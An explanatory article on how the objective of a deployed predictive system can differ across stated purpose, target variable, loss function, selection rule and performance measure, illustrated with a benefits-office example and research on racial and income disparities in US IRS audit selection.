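# Describing what a deployed predictive system is actually optimizing for

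## What "optimizing for" can mean in a deployed system

Tax authorities, benefits agencies, student-grant bodies and hospitals deal with far more people than their staff can review individually, so many of them use predictive systems to choose whom to audit, investigate or help. A predictive system takes what an organisation already records about a person (income, address, past claims) and computes a score, such as an estimate of how likely their tax return is to contain an error or how much their medical care will cost next year. A rule turns the scores into a list, and officials act on it. Developers usually create the scoring formula by training, which means fitting it to past cases whose outcomes the organisation knows.

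Training a predictive system minimizes a number, and in a narrow technical sense that is what the system is optimizing for. But the number is only one part of the arrangement that decides who gets a letter. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that a description of such a system should cover the predictions, the decisions officials make with them, and the outcomes that follow.

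A deployed system's "objective" can refer to at least five things, all of which can differ. The stated purpose is what the operator says the system is for. The target variable is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. The loss function is the penalty applied to each wrong prediction during training. The selection rule is the threshold, ranking or quota that turns predictions into decisions. The performance measure is the figure managers use to judge and adjust the system once it is running.

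### One office, five claims

A benefits office has enough staff to check two in five claims. This week's five claims are below. Suppose the office's estimates are exactly right, so that prediction error plays no part. The average overpayment on a claim is the chance of an overpayment multiplied by its size.

| Claim | Claimant's income | Chance of overpayment | Size, if any | Average overpayment | Hours to check | Average per hour |
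|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shift work | 60% | £200 | £120 | 1 | £120 |
| B | Shift work | 55% | £300 | £165 | 1 | £165 |
| C | Small business | 30% | £2,000 | £600 | 8 | £75 |
| D | Rented-out flat | 20% | £2,500 | £500 | 10 | £50 |
| E | Salary | 40% | £250 | £100 | 0.5 | £200 |

The office's stated purpose is to pay everyone the right amount, so underpayments count as errors too. Claim A also carries a 30% chance that the office owes the claimant £2,000. This adds £600 to A's expected error, bringing it to £720. An office that strictly followed its stated purpose would check A and C.

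The office's files, however, hold only the overpayments that officers found at past checks. Suppose the developers choose as the target variable whether a check found an overpayment. A and B then score highest, and it is accurate to say that the office looks for claims that are probably overpaid. If the developers choose the amount of the overpayment instead, C and D score highest, so the same files now lead the office to people with a business or a flat to let rather than shift workers.

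The choice of loss function can undo that change even if the target stays the same. Developers who predict amounts often penalise the square of each error, and the prediction that minimises squared error is the average, which is £600 for claim C. If they penalise the plain size of the error, the best prediction is the median, the middle value among many similar claims. Seven in ten claims like C contain no overpayment, so the median is £0. A prediction of £600 would miss by £840 on average, and a prediction of £0 by only £600. The medians for D and E are also £0, while those for A and B are £200 and £300. The office therefore goes back to checking shift workers, and it would be accurate to say that it looks for claims where a typical check finds something.

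The selection rule also affects what the system optimizes for. Ranking the claims and taking the top two means officers check two in five every week, however clean the claims are. In effect, the office looks for claims that are worse than the others that week. A rule to check any claim with more than a 25% chance of overpayment would select A, B, C and E this week and might select none the next. Liu and colleagues note that a threshold can come from a budget, or from weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss.

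The last meaning concerns the performance measure. Suppose the office went live with average amounts, and so checks C and D. Those two checks bring in £1,100 on average but take 18 hours, which is about £61 an hour. A manager who is judged on money recovered per officer hour asks the vendor to divide each prediction by the expected hours. The list becomes E and B, although the model, its target and its loss function have not changed. The amount recovered per hour rises to about £177. The total from the two checks falls to £265, though the office could spend the spare hours on more claims.

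The effective objective is the quantity that the whole arrangement, including the selection rule and the performance measure, in practice pursues. For this office it is now money recovered per hour of work, which appears neither in the stated purpose nor in the model. Nobody need have intended the consequences. The manager wanted a better quarterly figure and may never have noticed that business owners had dropped off the list. (Whether outcomes can define a system's purpose is a matter of dispute.)

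One way to test a guess about an effective objective is counterfactual selection, which means re-running the selection on the same people under a different objective and comparing who is selected. A single batch may not show which objective the system uses. A and B rank highest on both the chance of an overpayment and the median amount, so an observer who saw only that pair could not tell the two designs apart.

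### Who chooses the target

The facts about the five claims don't settle whether the office should predict errors or pounds. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a law review article on data mining and American employment law, is the usual source for the point that such a choice is a value judgment. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, makes the point briefly. An employer who wants software to find "good" applicants must first define "good" as something measurable. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and some definitions can disadvantage groups protected by discrimination law more than others.

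*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how a company's data science team chose what to predict. One of the two researchers spent six months with the team, which worked on a project for CarCorp, the paper's name for a subsidiary that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. The aim was to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team first took quality to mean that a particular dealer would finance the person. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had as rough ranges for about a tenth of the leads. People in the business believed that a score over 500 greatly improved a person's chances of financing, and the task became sorting people into those above and below 500. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, in which the score stands in for a dealer's decision, the decision for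 financeability, and financeability for quality.

The two versions would have treated people differently. Matching each person to the likeliest dealer gives almost everyone some chance of a loan, but it preserves the dealers' past preferences. A cut-off at 500 excludes everyone below it, but it might put people in front of dealers who would previously have passed them over. Passi and Barocas decline to say which is fairer, which seems right because the answer depends on whether one cares more about access to loans or about old biases in lending. They report that the team never argued about the choice in those terms. The team chose based on data, cost and feasibility, and the company halted the project when the model could not sort the borderline cases much better than chance.

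That was one team in one firm, but interviews elsewhere point the same way. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care. They found them flexible about whether a target captured what they cared about, while several held to firm cut-offs for predictive accuracy. One interviewee switched from predicting heart complications of diabetes to predicting kidney complications because the heart outcomes were hard to predict. Another adopted the standard accuracy measure for a tool that scored essays from one to six, and the resulting tool almost never gave a six. Students kept resubmitting their essays, some dozens of times, to try to get one.

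A system that chooses whom to help can rank people by their risk or by how much the help would change their outcome. Suppose the benefits office phones claimants to prevent mistakes. One claimant has a 60% chance of making an error, which a call would cut to 55%. Another has a 30% chance, which a call would cut to 5%. Ranking by risk puts the first claimant ahead. In Liu and colleagues' notation, it orders people by E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the intervention given what the records show. Ranking by effect puts the second claimant ahead, because it uses E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected difference the intervention makes. Liu and colleagues think there can be good reasons for either ranking, since putting the neediest first fits a common idea of fairness, but they want institutions to make the choice openly.

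### Proxies and traits

The word "proxy" has two meanings in this literature. A proxy label is a target variable that stands in for an outcome nobody records directly. For example, health costs may stand in for health needs. A proxy feature is an input that carries information about a trait that is not itself an input. For example, a postcode may carry information about ethnicity.

A system trained on a poor proxy label can predict the wrong thing very accurately. Passi and Barocas give the example of using arrests to measure crime. If police arrest members of one group more readily, the labels overstate that group's offending, and so do the predictions. Testing will not reveal this error, because the test cases have the same skewed labels. A proxy feature can affect predictions even when the label is sound.

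Skewed labels seem to do the most harm when other inputs act as proxies for group membership. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the training data in seven standard datasets, then tested the models on undamaged data. They removed members of a disadvantaged group, flipped that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, or varied how strongly the inputs revealed group membership. Removing group members did less harm than the field usually assumes, while skewed labels combined with strong proxies could do far more. This makes sense because skewed labels make group membership useful for prediction, and proxies reveal it to the model.

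The law partly determines which traits deserve this attention. A protected trait is one, such as race or sex, on which discrimination law forbids or restricts unequal treatment. A salient trait affects how people judge a system, although the law may not protect it. Examples are low income and the irregular shifts of claimants A and B. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that most discrimination statutes do not cover a system that sorts people into new classes unrelated to any protected trait, even if the sorting reinforces social inequality. The two kinds of trait also overlap. If an employer defines a good worker as one who is rarely late, poorer people with long commutes are at a disadvantage, and so are immigrants where they are poorer on average.

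Deleting the protected trait from the inputs is called fairness through unawareness. Ceccon and colleagues describe this remedy as ineffective because other inputs still encode the trait. Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them from an ethnic minority. In a district called Northside, 1,500 claims come from the minority and 500 from other people. In every district, overpayments are found in 30% of minority claims and 10% of the rest. A model that uses postcode but not ethnicity will estimate the risk at 25% in Northside and about 11% elsewhere. The office can check 4,000 claims, so it checks all 2,000 from Northside and a random quarter of the remaining 8,000. As a result, it checks 81% of minority claims and 30% of all others.

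Suppose instead that ethnicity makes no difference to overpayments, and Northside's rate is 25% for all its residents because a large employer there reports wages late. The scores, the 81% and the 30% would all stay the same. The disparity would be just as real for the people who receive the letters, but the model would be picking up late wage reports, and minority claimants would be over-represented because of where they live. A correlation between selection and a trait therefore does not show that the system is selecting for the trait. To tell the two situations apart, an auditor would have to compare minority and other claimants within Northside (30% against 10% in the first case, 25% for both in the second). Formal definitions of proxy discrimination are attempts to make this distinction precise.

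Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a firm whose software estimated which employees would soon quit. Distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. Evolv stopped using distance, knowing that residential segregation could make it correlate with race, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to determine how strong such a correlation must be to cause concern, or how useful an input must be to justify keeping it.

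How much the other inputs reveal about a deleted trait also has to be measured case by case. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* measured this for race, using the health records of more than 7.7 million patients. Machine learning applied to names and locations identified patients' race better than the standard statistical method, mainly because it did better on minority groups. But the study reports evidence against the theoretical worry that such indirect encodings of race undercut the legal rule against classifying people by race. Deleting a trait doesn't guarantee that the remaining data won't reveal it, but large datasets don't necessarily reveal it completely.

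### Outcomes known only for the people selected

The office learns whether a claim was overpaid only if an officer checks it. This is the problem of selective labels, where outcomes are known only for the people selected by a system or by the officials before it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising the problem for machine learning. By then, medical statisticians had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test.

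Suppose 15% of claims are overpaid in every district, but officers check 80% of Northside's 2,000 claims and 30% of the other 8,000. They find 240 overpayments in Northside and 360 elsewhere. If the office files every unchecked claim as correct, its records show an overpayment rate of 12% in Northside and 4.5% elsewhere. A model trained on those records will send officers back to Northside, where they will find more overpayments because they are checking a larger share of the claims.

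Leaving the unchecked claims out of the training data fixes this example only because the officers picked claims at random within each district. In most real systems, people don't choose which cases to check at random. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees built a model to flag coeliac disease among general clinic patients, and it predicted test results well. The interviewee then realised that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, so the model's accuracy on those patients was little guide to how it would perform on everyone else. The team found no way to solve this and dropped the project.

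The difficulty gets worse when the person choosing which claims to check saw things that were not recorded, such as a claimant's manner at the counter. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that in such cases the data may support only a range of answers about how an algorithm would compare with the human decisions. A single answer requires that selection depended only on recorded information and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. An office can meet both conditions by drawing some of its checks at random. If the benefits office chose 400 of its 4,000 checks this way, it would have a fair estimate of what is in the claims it normally leaves unchecked, though it would also visit some people whose claims are in order.

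## US tax credit audits: how the choice of target changes which race is audited more

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, audits a random sample of returns each year through its National Research Program. Examiners check these returns almost line by line to estimate how much tax people fail to report. About 2% of the audited returns for 2014 came from this program. The IRS chose the rest because something about them looked worth checking, and it keeps most details of how it chooses confidential.

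Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024; published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 2025) used the random audits to investigate why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. The team, which included IRS and Treasury researchers, had about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, the 780,627 ordinary audits of those returns, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race or use it to select returns for audit.

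Most of the paper concerns people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays out the difference. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it in 2014 and received $2,122 on average. The maximum credit ran from $496 for a worker without children to $6,143 for one with three or more. A child counts only if they are young enough, have a qualifying relationship to the claimant, and lived with the claimant for more than half the year. The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of claimants by mail. It opens about two-thirds of them before paying the refund, which it then typically holds until the audit ends.

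### Estimating race from names and addresses

The range of 2.9 to 4.7 reflects how the team dealt with not knowing anyone's race. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Mortgage applications supplied the racial breakdown of first names. Census data supplied it for surnames and for block groups, which are areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. Bayes' rule combines the three:

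Pr(Black | first name, surname, area) ∝ Pr(first name | Black) × Pr(surname | Black) × Pr(area | Black) × Pr(Black)

The same product for non-Black people gives a second number, and scaling the two to add up to one gives the probability. Multiplying assumes that, among people of the same race, names are unrelated to where people live. Elzayn and colleagues concede that this is probably false, but they found that the resulting probabilities tracked self-reported race in voter records reasonably well.

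Two estimators use these probabilities to compare audit rates by race. The probabilistic estimator counts someone with an 80% chance of being Black as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. The linear estimator fits a straight line to audits against the probability of being Black, and takes the line's rise from probability zero to probability one as the gap in audit rates.

Suppose 2,000 taxpayers fall into two equal groups. Based on names and addresses, each person has an 80% chance of being Black in the first group and a 10% chance in the second. In both groups, the agency audits 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others, so the true gap is 2 percentage points. The groups' overall audit rates are 2.6% and 1.2%. Counting each person as partly Black and partly non-Black, in proportion to these probabilities, gives audit rates of about 2.4% for Black taxpayers and 1.5% for others.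 That gap is only about 1 point because some audits of Black taxpayers are counted as audits of non-Black taxpayers. A line fitted to audit rate against probability rises by 1.4 points as the probability rises by 0.7, so its slope gives the correct gap of 2 points.

Audit risk might also be 0.7 points higher for everyone in the first group, whatever their race, for example because incomes are lower there. The true gap would then grow to about 2.5 points, because most of the Black taxpayers are in that group. The first method would give about 1.5 points and the second 3.0, so the true gap would lie between the two estimates.

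The general result has the same shape. Write *Y* for whether someone is audited, *B* for whether they are Black, *b* for the estimated probability, and *D* for the true gap. In a large sample the two estimates approach

D(probabilistic) = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

D(linear) = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the agency audits those who are Black more often. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the agency audits those with more typically Black names and neighbourhoods more often. If both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

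That condition is an assumption, which the team tested by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter registration records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for claimants of the credit. For people who didn't claim it, the second covariance was not clearly positive or negative.

The same records allow a more direct check of the national estimates. When the North Carolina sample is weighted to resemble the whole country, the audit-rate gap by self-reported race is 1.28 percentage points among all taxpayers and 2.39 among claimants. Both fall within the national estimates of 0.81 to 1.34 points and 1.96 to 2.90 points. Among non-claimants, the self-reported gap is 0.27 points, above the estimated range of 0.10 to 0.18. So the bounds seem trustworthy for all taxpayers and for claimants, where the paper relies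 on them, and less so for non-claimants, though the gap in that group is small by any of these measures.

For all taxpayers, the lower estimate of the gap is an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers against 0.43% for others, and the upper estimate is 1.71% against 0.36%. The team found similar gaps for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018. Journal of Accountancy's *Research finds algorithms, unscrupulous preparers behind audit bias* reports that Tom Hertz, an IRS researcher who co-wrote the paper, told a 2023 conference that follow-up work had replicated the gap. The IRS told the Senate Finance Committee in a 2023 letter that internal work had validated the general findings. These confirmations are not fully independent, because Hertz worked on the original and the follow-up also had to estimate race, so the checks against self-reported race are stronger evidence.

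### Two explanations that fall short

On the authors' preferred breakdown, racial differences in audit rates among people who claim the credit account for 70% to 73% of the overall gap. Only about a fifth arises because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits claimants of any race more often than other taxpayers (1.45% against 0.31%). Other reasonable breakdowns put the share due to differences among claimants anywhere from 32% to 83%.

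By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. The gap was widest for single men with dependents. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, gives rates of 7.73% for Black men in this group and 3.46% for the others.

Perhaps, then, Black claimants underreport more tax. Testing this runs into selective labels, since ordinary audits reveal underreporting only on returns that the IRS chose to audit. Bayes' rule shows where the random audits help:

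Pr(audit | race, amount) = Pr(amount | audit, race) × Pr(audit | race) / Pr(amount | race)

Here "amount" is the tax a person failed to report. The first term on the right comes from ordinary audits, and the second comes from the estimates above. The last term is the share of all claimants of a given race who underreport by that amount, including those the IRS never contacted, so it can come only from a random sample.

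Elzayn and colleagues sorted claimants who had underreported into ten equal bands by amount and put the rest in a separate band. Black claimants tended to be in higher bands, but within every band the IRS audited them at a higher rate than other claimants. Differences in the amount of underreporting therefore cannot fully explain the difference in audit rates.

### Five ways to choose the same number of claimants

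The bands are broad, however, and the IRS audits fewer than 1.5% of claimants. Auditing only the very worst returns could still produce the gap if most of those returns came from Black claimants. To test this, the team simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit. They treated the randomly audited claimants as the whole population, using weights to correct for the sampling design, then ranked them by each method and selected the top 1.45%.

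This works because examiners had already checked every return in the pool, so the team could see what an audit would have found on returns the IRS would never have picked.

Two of the rankings use the true amounts that examiners found. No tax agency could do this, since it would need to know the result of each audit beforehand, but these rankings show the effect of a target when prediction is perfect. The other two use predictions from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The team trained it on four-fifths of the random audits and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every return had a prediction. The inputs were largely those available to the IRS, and excluded race, sex, age and location.

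| How claimants are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | +1.96 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | +1.08 |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | +1.75 |

"Total underreporting" means the full amount by which a return understated what the person owed, whatever the cause. "Credit overclaims" means only the part that came from claiming too much of the Earned Income Tax Credit and two other refundable credits, one for children and one for college costs.

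The IRS would audit Black claimants at less than half the rate of others if it targeted the largest total amounts, but at nearly twice the rate if it targeted the largest credit overclaims. Both cases involve the same people, number of audits and information. These figures use the probabilistic estimator, which tends to understate gaps, but the linear estimator gives gaps in the same directions (−1.3 and −1.9 points for the two rankings by total, +1.7 and +2.6 for the two by credits).

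### The target and the prediction error

The table separates the effect of the agency's choice of target from the effect of its prediction errors. In the two rankings by true amounts, where prediction plays no part, changing the target from total underreporting to credit overclaims moves the gap from −0.89 to +1.08, a swing of 1.97 points. Ranking by predicted instead of true credit overclaims widens the gap by another 0.67 points, to 1.75. The remaining 0.21 points between that and the actual IRS selection must come from something the simulation doesn't capture. On this accounting, the change of target explains 1.97 of the 2.85 points between the first ranking and actual practice, or about 70%.

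Each step's effect depends on which step comes first, though. If prediction comes first, replacing true totals with predicted totals moves the gap from −0.89 to −1.26 points, so prediction error lowers the relative audit rate of Black claimants. Changing the target then moves the gap by 3.01 points. With both targets, prediction error enlarged the gap the target had already produced, so whether it raised or lowered the relative audit rate of Black claimants depended on the target.

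If the IRS kept credit overclaims as its target and predicted them perfectly, the racial gap in audit rates would fall by less than half, from 1.96 points to 1.08.

For the credit target, Elzayn and colleagues also worked out which errors were responsible. Call a return a false positive if the predictions select it but the true amounts would not, and a false negative if the reverse holds. The false positive rate was 2.24% for Black claimants and 0.89% for others. The false negative rate was 71.5% and 82.3%. So the model more often selected Black claimants it should have left alone, and more often missed other claimants it should have selected. The extra gap is

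(1 − c_N)(π_B − π_N) + c_N(ν_N − ν_B) − D_O(ν_B + π_B)

where π is a group's false positive rate, ν is its false negative rate, c_N is the share of non-Black claimants whom the true amounts would select, and D_O is the gap that the true amounts would produce. In percentage points this comes to 1.333 + 0.132 − 0.796 = 0.669. The subtraction is there because errors of either kind also blur the difference that perfect selection would have produced. Nearly all of the extra gap comes from false positives.

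The IRS's own risk measure has a similar pattern. The agency scores how likely a taxpayer is to have claimed a child who doesn't qualify, and the team compared those scores with what the random audits found. The false positive rate was 5% for Black taxpayers and 3% for others, and the false negative rate was 76% for Black taxpayers and 84% for others.

Birth records may be part of the reason. The IRS uses them to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and a father's relationship is harder to verify when his name is missing. Among children claimed for the credit, information about the father was missing for 53.6% of those on Black taxpayers' returns and 36.9% of those on others' returns. Information about the mother was missing for about 15% in both groups. This is consistent with the wide gap among single men who claim children, but doesn't prove that missing records caused it.

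The team then found that six of the twenty most important inputs to their credit model differed markedly by race. Retraining without those six made the racial gap much smaller and detected about as much overclaiming. This suggests that the six inputs separated claimants by race more than they helped find overclaims at the top of the list. The authors point out that this doesn't show the IRS could drop the same six, because its own model is different.

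### Children who don't qualify and income that goes unreported

The choice of target can change which claimant ranks higher for audit. In an invented example, one claimant runs a business and hides enough income to avoid $20,000 in tax and appear eligible for a $3,000 credit. Another claims three children who don't qualify and receives $8,000 in credits. The first claimant ranks higher by total underreporting ($23,000 against $8,000), but the second ranks higher by overclaimed credits alone ($8,000 against $3,000).

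The returns selected in the simulations look much like these two people.

| Ranking | Average underreported tax | Average credit overclaim | Returns with an error about a dependent | Returns with hidden business income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True total underreporting | $22,578 | $3,909 | 27% | 86% |
| Predicted total underreporting | $10,164 | $2,174 | 4% | 84% |
| True credit overclaims | $9,595 | $8,191 | 80% | 27% |
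| Predicted credit overclaims | $5,952 | $5,144 | 33% | 31% |

Each credit has a maximum, which limits how much anyone can overclaim, but there is no such limit on hidden income. The largest totals therefore come mainly from people with high real incomes who report so little that they appear to qualify for the credit. The largest overclaims come mainly from mistakes or lies about children, because the amount a claimant receives depends so much on them.

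The two kinds of error are unevenly spread by race. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that 26.6% of Black claimants' returns had an error about a dependent, against 16.3% of others', and that 33.5% wrongly used head of household status, which is for unmarried people who support a dependent, against 19.3%. Underreported business income was slightly less common among Black claimants (15.9% against 18.1%), and the relative difference widens with the amount. About 1.0% of Black claimants and 2.0% of others were in the top tenth of those who underreported business income, and 0.05% and 0.21% were in the top hundredth. A selection of only 1.45% of claimants draws heavily on these largest amounts, so Black claimants can be scarce at the top of the list even though they underreport more than others in general.

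The paper suggests marriage rates as one reason that errors about children differ by race, though it doesn't try to explain the difference. Under rules written by Congress, a person who lives with an unmarried partner generally cannot claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. The errors that the credit target detects may therefore come partly from a poor fit between the rules and the way people live, and not only from carelessness or fraud.

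### How far the simulations describe the real system

The reversal in the simulations follows from the random audits and the estimates of race, so it can be established without knowing the IRS's algorithm. The claim that the IRS's own choice of target contributed to the gap in 2014 requires evidence about the real system. The IRS shared information about its selection process with members of the team but restricted what they could publish, so readers have to judge that claim without seeing everything the team was told.

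Part of that argument rests on public documents. About three-quarters of the claimants audited for 2014 were selected through the Dependent Database, an automated program that flags and scores returns. *IRS Return Selection* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the program as a way to identify taxpayers who may not be eligible for the credit. The Dependent Database accounts for 78.5% of the racial gap in audits among claimants, only slightly more than its share of the audits, so other selection methods evidently produced a gap too.

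Selecting on predicted credit overclaims gives audit rates of 2.84% and 1.09%, close to the actual 3.00% and 1.04%. On its own, this similarity is weak evidence that overclaims are the real target, because many different rankings could produce the same two rates. But the actual rates are strong evidence against total underreporting as the target, because selecting on it reverses which race is audited more.

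The better evidence comes from individual returns. The team applied simplified versions of both models to all claimants for 2014 and compared the predictions with the IRS's actual audits. Audits were strongly associated with predicted credit overclaims and much less so with predicted total underreporting, a pattern that a coincidence in the overall rates would not produce.

In May 2023, Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims" (EITC is the Earned Income Tax Credit). This is close to an admission that the agency was focusing on EITC overclaims at the time, although Werfel also stressed in the letter that estimates of audit rates by race were highly uncertain.

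However, the simulated target differed somewhat from the real one. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the Dependent Database first applied rules to flag suspicious returns, and then a scoring model predicted whether an audit would end in "change" or "no change", not how many dollars a person had overclaimed. Officials told GAO that most of the rules were meant to check relationships, residency and duplicate claims for the same child. The focus on credits thus seems to have come largely from the rules, before the model scored any returns.

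When Elzayn and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a claimant had overclaimed credits by more than $100, the gap was smaller than when they trained it to predict the amount overclaimed. A simulation closer to the real design might therefore fall further short of 1.96 points than the published one, and the rules, the outside databases or the training data might account for more of the gap. According to GAO, the scoring model was trained on the results of past audits. Selective labels could have affected the real scores if those were mostly ordinary audits. The simulations avoid this problem.

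The paper's abstract attributes the gap among claimants largely to "a policy decision" to prioritise credit overclaims. There is good evidence that the system targeted overclaims, but less evidence that anyone weighed this target against the alternative. GAO found in 2015 that the IRS division responsible for these audits had no established objectives for selecting them. The division dealt mainly with refundable credits, and its tools screened for problems with them. "Effective objective" is probably the safer term, since it doesn't imply that officials chose between the two targets. The focus on overclaims was still a matter of policy in the sense that the IRS could have done otherwise, and the paper notes that Congress does not require the agency to put credit overclaims ahead of other underreporting.

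It is uncertain how much of the gap in the real system is due to the choice of target, and what would happen if the IRS changed that target. The simulations assume that people would file the same returns and that examiners could find hidden business income as reliably in routine audits as in the random audits, which are more intensive and cost more. The findings compare Black taxpayers with everyone else, including Hispanic taxpayers, so they provide little information about other disparities. They also do not rule out unequal treatment of similar returns at higher incomes, where selection may depend more on human judgment.

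### The case for pursuing overclaimed credits first

The IRS has legitimate reasons to audit refundable credits. When someone overclaims one, the government may pay out money it never owed. GAO put improper payments of the Earned Income Tax Credit at $17.7 billion in 2014, about 27% of spending on the credit. Federal law requires agencies to estimate and reduce such payments. An audit before the refund goes out can prevent an improper payment, which is easier than recovering the money later from a household with little to spare. IRS officials also told GAO that these audits are narrow and quick, so the agency can do more of them.

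There is also a political argument for the high audit rate among claimants. It goes back to a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration, which preserved funding for the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement. Someone who values the credit might accept extra audits to keep it.

A commentary on the blog Procedurally Taxing disputes the legal part of this. It argues that the law on improper payments requires agencies to have a strategy, which could consist of education and outreach, but does not require audits. It also argues that a dollar lost to an overclaimed credit is worth the same as a dollar lost to hidden income, and that only "value-laden biases" lead people to treat them differently. This seems right as a matter of revenue, but it is less persuasive for an agency that has to answer for a specific programme's error rate and would look negligent if it ignored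 a quarter of the programme's spending.

Selecting returns by predicted total underreporting would still catch many overclaimed credits. In the simulation, 82% of the returns selected this way had overclaimed a credit. The IRS would find an average of $2,174 in overclaims per selected return, less than half the $5,144 it would find by targeting overclaims directly. But it would find an average of $10,164 in underreported tax of all kinds, instead of $5,952. Elzayn and colleagues recommend moving towards the broader target "at least in part", which would allow an agency to consider both amounts.

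## US tax audits: predicting errors, predicting dollars and counting unanswered letters

What the IRS chooses to predict also affects how it divides audits between richer and poorer people. In 2014 it audited people who reported almost no income at a higher rate than any other income group except those earning close to $1 million. The random audits show a different pattern in the errors themselves. The share of people who understate their tax rises with income, and the average amount is largest in the top tenth. (Examiners miss some evasion by the rich even in random audits, so the real mismatch is probably larger.)

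*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the design of a predictive model could produce such a mismatch. Vertical equity, a term from public finance, means treating people with different incomes differently in appropriate ways. The team used about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014, training models on three-quarters of them and testing on the rest. They counted a return as an error if it understated the tax by more than $200. They then selected the top 0.644% of returns as ranked by each model, matching the average audit rate over those years, or about 1.1 million audits a year.

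### Errors and dollars

Suppose two people claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. One claims a nephew who may not have lived with them for long enough, and there is an 80% chance of a $1,500 error. The other runs a business that takes in a lot of cash, and there is a 30% chance of a $20,000 error. A classifier, which predicts whether a return contains an error, ranks the first person higher for audit, while a regression model, which predicts the amount of the error, ranks the second higher because the expected error is $6,000 rather than $1,200.

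Black and colleagues tried both kinds of model. Their simplest classifier was linear discriminant analysis, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. The IRS has historically used some form of it. The flexible models were random forests and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table compares the models with a perfect selection of the largest errors.

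| How returns are ranked | Audits finding $200 or less | Tax found per year | Cost of audits per year | Overlap with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True amount (perfect selection) | 0% | $29.4bn | $0.33bn | 100% |
| Chance of error, linear model | 12.8% | $6.1bn | $0.21bn | 9% |
| Chance of error, random forest | 3.5% | $3.1bn | $0.08bn | under 1% |
| Chance of error, gradient boosting | 4.2% | $4.1bn | $0.08bn | under 1% |
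| Amount, random forest | 23.3% | $10.2bn | $0.50bn | 23% |
| Amount, gradient boosting | 20.0% | $10.2bn | $0.50bn | 22% |

The flexible classifiers were very good at finding errors, but the errors were small. The random forest classifier selected people almost entirely from the lower-middle and middle of the income range, and nobody from the top fifth. The less accurate linear model selected more people as income rose, and found about twice as much tax.

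This probably happened because high earners' errors, though more common, are harder to predict. Suppose 60% of high earners underreport, but their returns look so alike that a model gives each one a 60% chance of containing an error. Only 40% of low earners underreport, but the model gives a few of their returns a 95% chance. An agency that audits fewer than one return in a hundred will audit only those few.

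Predicting amounts moved the audits back up the income scale, close to the pattern that perfect selection would produce. The average audit found about $9,100 instead of $2,700, but many more audits found little or nothing. On these figures, the random forest that predicted amounts would audit about 260,000 people a year who owed $200 or less, compared with about 40,000 for the one that predicted errors. An agency that mainly wants to avoid auditing honest people therefore has reason to prefer the model that predicts errors.

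The $200 threshold also affects who is selected. Raising it to $1,000 made little difference, but raising it to $5,000 shifted the random forest classifier further towards lower incomes. At $10,000 the classifier selected high earners almost exclusively, and 64% of its audits counted as finding no error. The paper counts any audit that finds less than the threshold as finding no error, so some of those audits probably found several thousand dollars.

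Black and colleagues also kept the classifier and tried to make it fairer by adding constraints. Standard methods can require a model to flag the same share of people in each income group, or to catch the same share of those who underreport. The constraints held across all the model's predictions, but not among the top 0.644%, which are the only ones that lead to an audit. Two of the three constraints cut the tax found from $3.1 billion to under $0.7 billion. A direct rule that audit rates must never fall as income rises reduced the total by only about $50 million, but changing the target was still much more effective, since the regression models found more than three times as much tax.

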